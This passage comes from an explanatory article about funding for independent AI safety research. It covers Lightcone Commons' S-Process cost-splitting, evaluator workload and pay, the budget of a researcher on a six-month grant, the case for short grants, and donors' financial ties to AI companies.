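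It also deals with the legal problem that troubled Parikh. If an individual's work qualifies as charitable, the platform arranges for a charity to receive the money on their behalf. An ordinary company can sign contracts with recipients that are not charities. Habryka warned that sending money to Russia or India was nearly impossible. A reader in India suggested a paid research contract instead of a grant, because Indian law treats payment for services differently from foreign donations. Habryka thought this might be much easier and promised to look into it.

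### How Lightcone Commons divides the cost

The platform adapts the S-Process, a method that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund already used. The S stands for "simulation", because donors can see where their money would go before they commit it. In the version described by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), each evaluator states how valuable it would be to give each applicant more money, depending on how much the applicant has already received. Software then lets the evaluators take turns allocating money to the applicant they most value funding at that point.

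On Lightcone Commons it works roughly like this:

1. Each evaluator lists projects in order of priority, with the amount each should receive before money moves to the next.
2. Each donor makes a similar list, which can contain projects, evaluators or both. Money given to an evaluator follows the evaluator's list.
3. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total.
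4. If one of them wants to give the project more than the other does, that donor pays the rest alone.

In an invented example, an independent researcher asks for $60,000. Anna is giving away $300,000 in the round and would give the researcher up to $40,000. Ben is giving away $100,000 and would give the full $60,000. They split the first $40,000 three to one, and Ben pays the last $20,000.

| | Anna pays | Ben pays | Researcher receives |
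|---|---|---|---|
| First $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Next $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Anna was willing to pay $40,000 but spent only $30,000, so the other $10,000 goes to something lower on her list. The researcher would have received $40,000 if Ben hadn't contributed, and Ben would have had to pay for everything if Anna hadn't.

The method suits unusual applicants because nobody can veto a grant. A single enthusiastic donor or evaluator with enough money is sufficient.

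But that person has to notice the application. Zvi Mowshowitz helped evaluate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and described the workload in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Over 200 applications remained after a first filter, and each evaluator was expected to spend about 30 hours on the round. That is about nine minutes per application, with no time left for discussion. Mowshowitz consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt short of time.

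Lightcone Commons eases the pressure by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field, and Mowshowitz planned to do so. A screening team reads every application and gives it initial ratings and a Pangram score for AI-written text. One reader wondered whether the team's ratings would influence funding before an evaluator had read an application. An unknown researcher with an unfamiliar idea might get only those ratings, with no evaluator reading the application.

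The evaluators' pay also favours bigger grants. Their 2% comes to $1,000 on a $50,000 grant to one person and $10,000 on a $500,000 grant to an organisation, but the larger grant probably doesn't take ten times as long to assess.

However, evaluators can recommend people who never applied. Soares and Yudkowsky were among the first evaluators, and Habryka has read LessWrong closely for years. A writer whose posts impress one of them could receive money without applying, so forum writing may still help people get funding even though the fund that once rewarded it has closed.

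Lightcone Commons has now decided its first round of grants, but it is unclear how much went to individuals. Donors choose whether to publish their grants, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, so even a complete list of published grants could misstate the share that went to individuals. The Transformative AI Fund promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, with a breakdown by size and subject, though a breakdown by type of recipient would help independent researchers more.

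### An independent researcher's budget

An independent researcher earns less than the amount of a grant suggests. Suppose a researcher in the United States receives $50,000 for six months, which matches the fund's estimate of $100,000 a year. The table compares someone whose next grant starts immediately with someone who waits three months. The costs are invented, and real costs vary a good deal from place to place.

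| | No gap | Three-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Taxes and social insurance, at 25% | −$12,500 | −$12,500 |
| Health insurance, at $600 a month | −$3,600 | −$5,400 |
| Computer, software and a desk | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Left to live on | $30,900 | $29,100 |
| Months it must cover | 6 | 9 |
| Per month | $5,150 | $3,233 |

The gap reduces the monthly amount by 37%. If rent, food and everything else cost $3,500 a month, the researcher without a gap saves $9,900, and the one with a gap runs out of money just before the next grant arrives. At the $5,000 a month Möhn settled on, with the same costs, someone with a three-month gap would have $1,567 a month.

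A gap of that length would not be unusual. Lightcone Commons normally announces its decisions two months after applications close and pays within another month. To avoid a gap, a researcher with a six-month grant has to apply by the end of the third month, halfway through the work. If that application fails, the next round is three months away. Möhn's results after much longer than three months were not good enough to renew his support. The Long-Term Future Fund was quicker in 2022 and early 2023, with a median response time of 29 days.

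Habryka told a reader who complained about the wait that he hoped to hold monthly rounds from early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks. Lightcone Commons also lets a donor give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants, so that researchers can be paid sooner. If that person pays a researcher $10,000 and the next round awards the researcher $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award refills the budget and the researcher receives the other $40,000. If the round awards nothing, the researcher keeps the $10,000. An early payment like this would cover much of a three-month gap, but such grants were limited in the first round.

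Researchers can still be rejected even when funders decide quickly. The old fund approved half of the applications it fully evaluated. At that rate, someone who already had a six-month grant would have a one in eight chance of winning the three more in a row needed to work for two years. The real odds are probably better, because a researcher with good results is a stronger applicant than a newcomer and can apply to several funders. They are still much worse than those of a PhD student with guaranteed funding.

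### The case for short grants

Short grants exist mainly because funders know so little about the people they support. With $1 million, a funder can pay 20 people $50,000 each for six months, or five people $200,000 each for two years. If only one applicant in ten will do valuable work and nobody can tell which, the 20 short grants will reach two of them on average, while the five long grants will have only about a 41% chance of reaching at least one. After the short grants end, the funder can give longer ones to the people who did well.

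This works only if six months is long enough to tell. It probably is for a replication, since Cunningham and Riggs produced two in a few months. It is much too short for research like Wentworth's, whose theory still lacked a major empirical test two years after he announced the project. Someone who must apply again after three months has a strong incentive to choose a small question with a quick answer. A sensible compromise would be six months for a first grant and at least a year for later grants. The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes did something similar, as with Turner, whose early grants were for about $30,000.

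An unsuccessful short grant can also be hard to explain to an employer. In an online discussion soon after FTX's collapse, one alignment researcher pointed out that someone who finishes a mediocre PhD at least has the title, whereas two years of independent research with little to show for it looks bad on a CV. Another participant replied that grants for independent alignment research were still easier to get than a place on many PhD programmes, some of which accept fewer than one applicant in ten. Both could be right, in which case independent research is a better choice for people who already have another qualification to fall back on.

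### Independence from AI companies

The strongest reason to pay independent researchers is that they don't work for the companies whose products they study. In 2024 the manager who defended the Long-Term Future Fund observed that AI companies fund much of technical safety research through their own teams. Employees of these companies, and people who hope to work there, may hesitate to criticise them in public. The manager wanted at least some researchers who could say openly that a company was acting irresponsibly. After FTX collapsed, someone else worried that a lack of grants would push people into company jobs that were not the best choice for them.

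The fund was never entirely independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of its money in 2022. The fund then tried to reduce that share. As a temporary measure, Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

Today's donors are also tied to AI companies through their investments. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money invested in AI. The two account for about three-fifths of the money on Lightcone Commons' first list. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since gone public, and some of its employees are likely to become donors.

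A donor who owns shares in a company has less control over a researcher than an employer does. Redwood Research, for example, investigated rogue AI agents at OpenAI while funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. An independent researcher on $50,000 is more vulnerable, since one displeased donor could end their career. Lightcone Commons slightly reduces this risk, because no donor can block another's grant.

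A more likely problem is that all the donors could lose money at once. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. After such a fall, donors whose wealth is mostly in AI shares would have much less to give, as happened when FTX failed. Another person suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress slowed. But a researcher halfway through a six-month grant usually lacks the reserves that large organisations often have.
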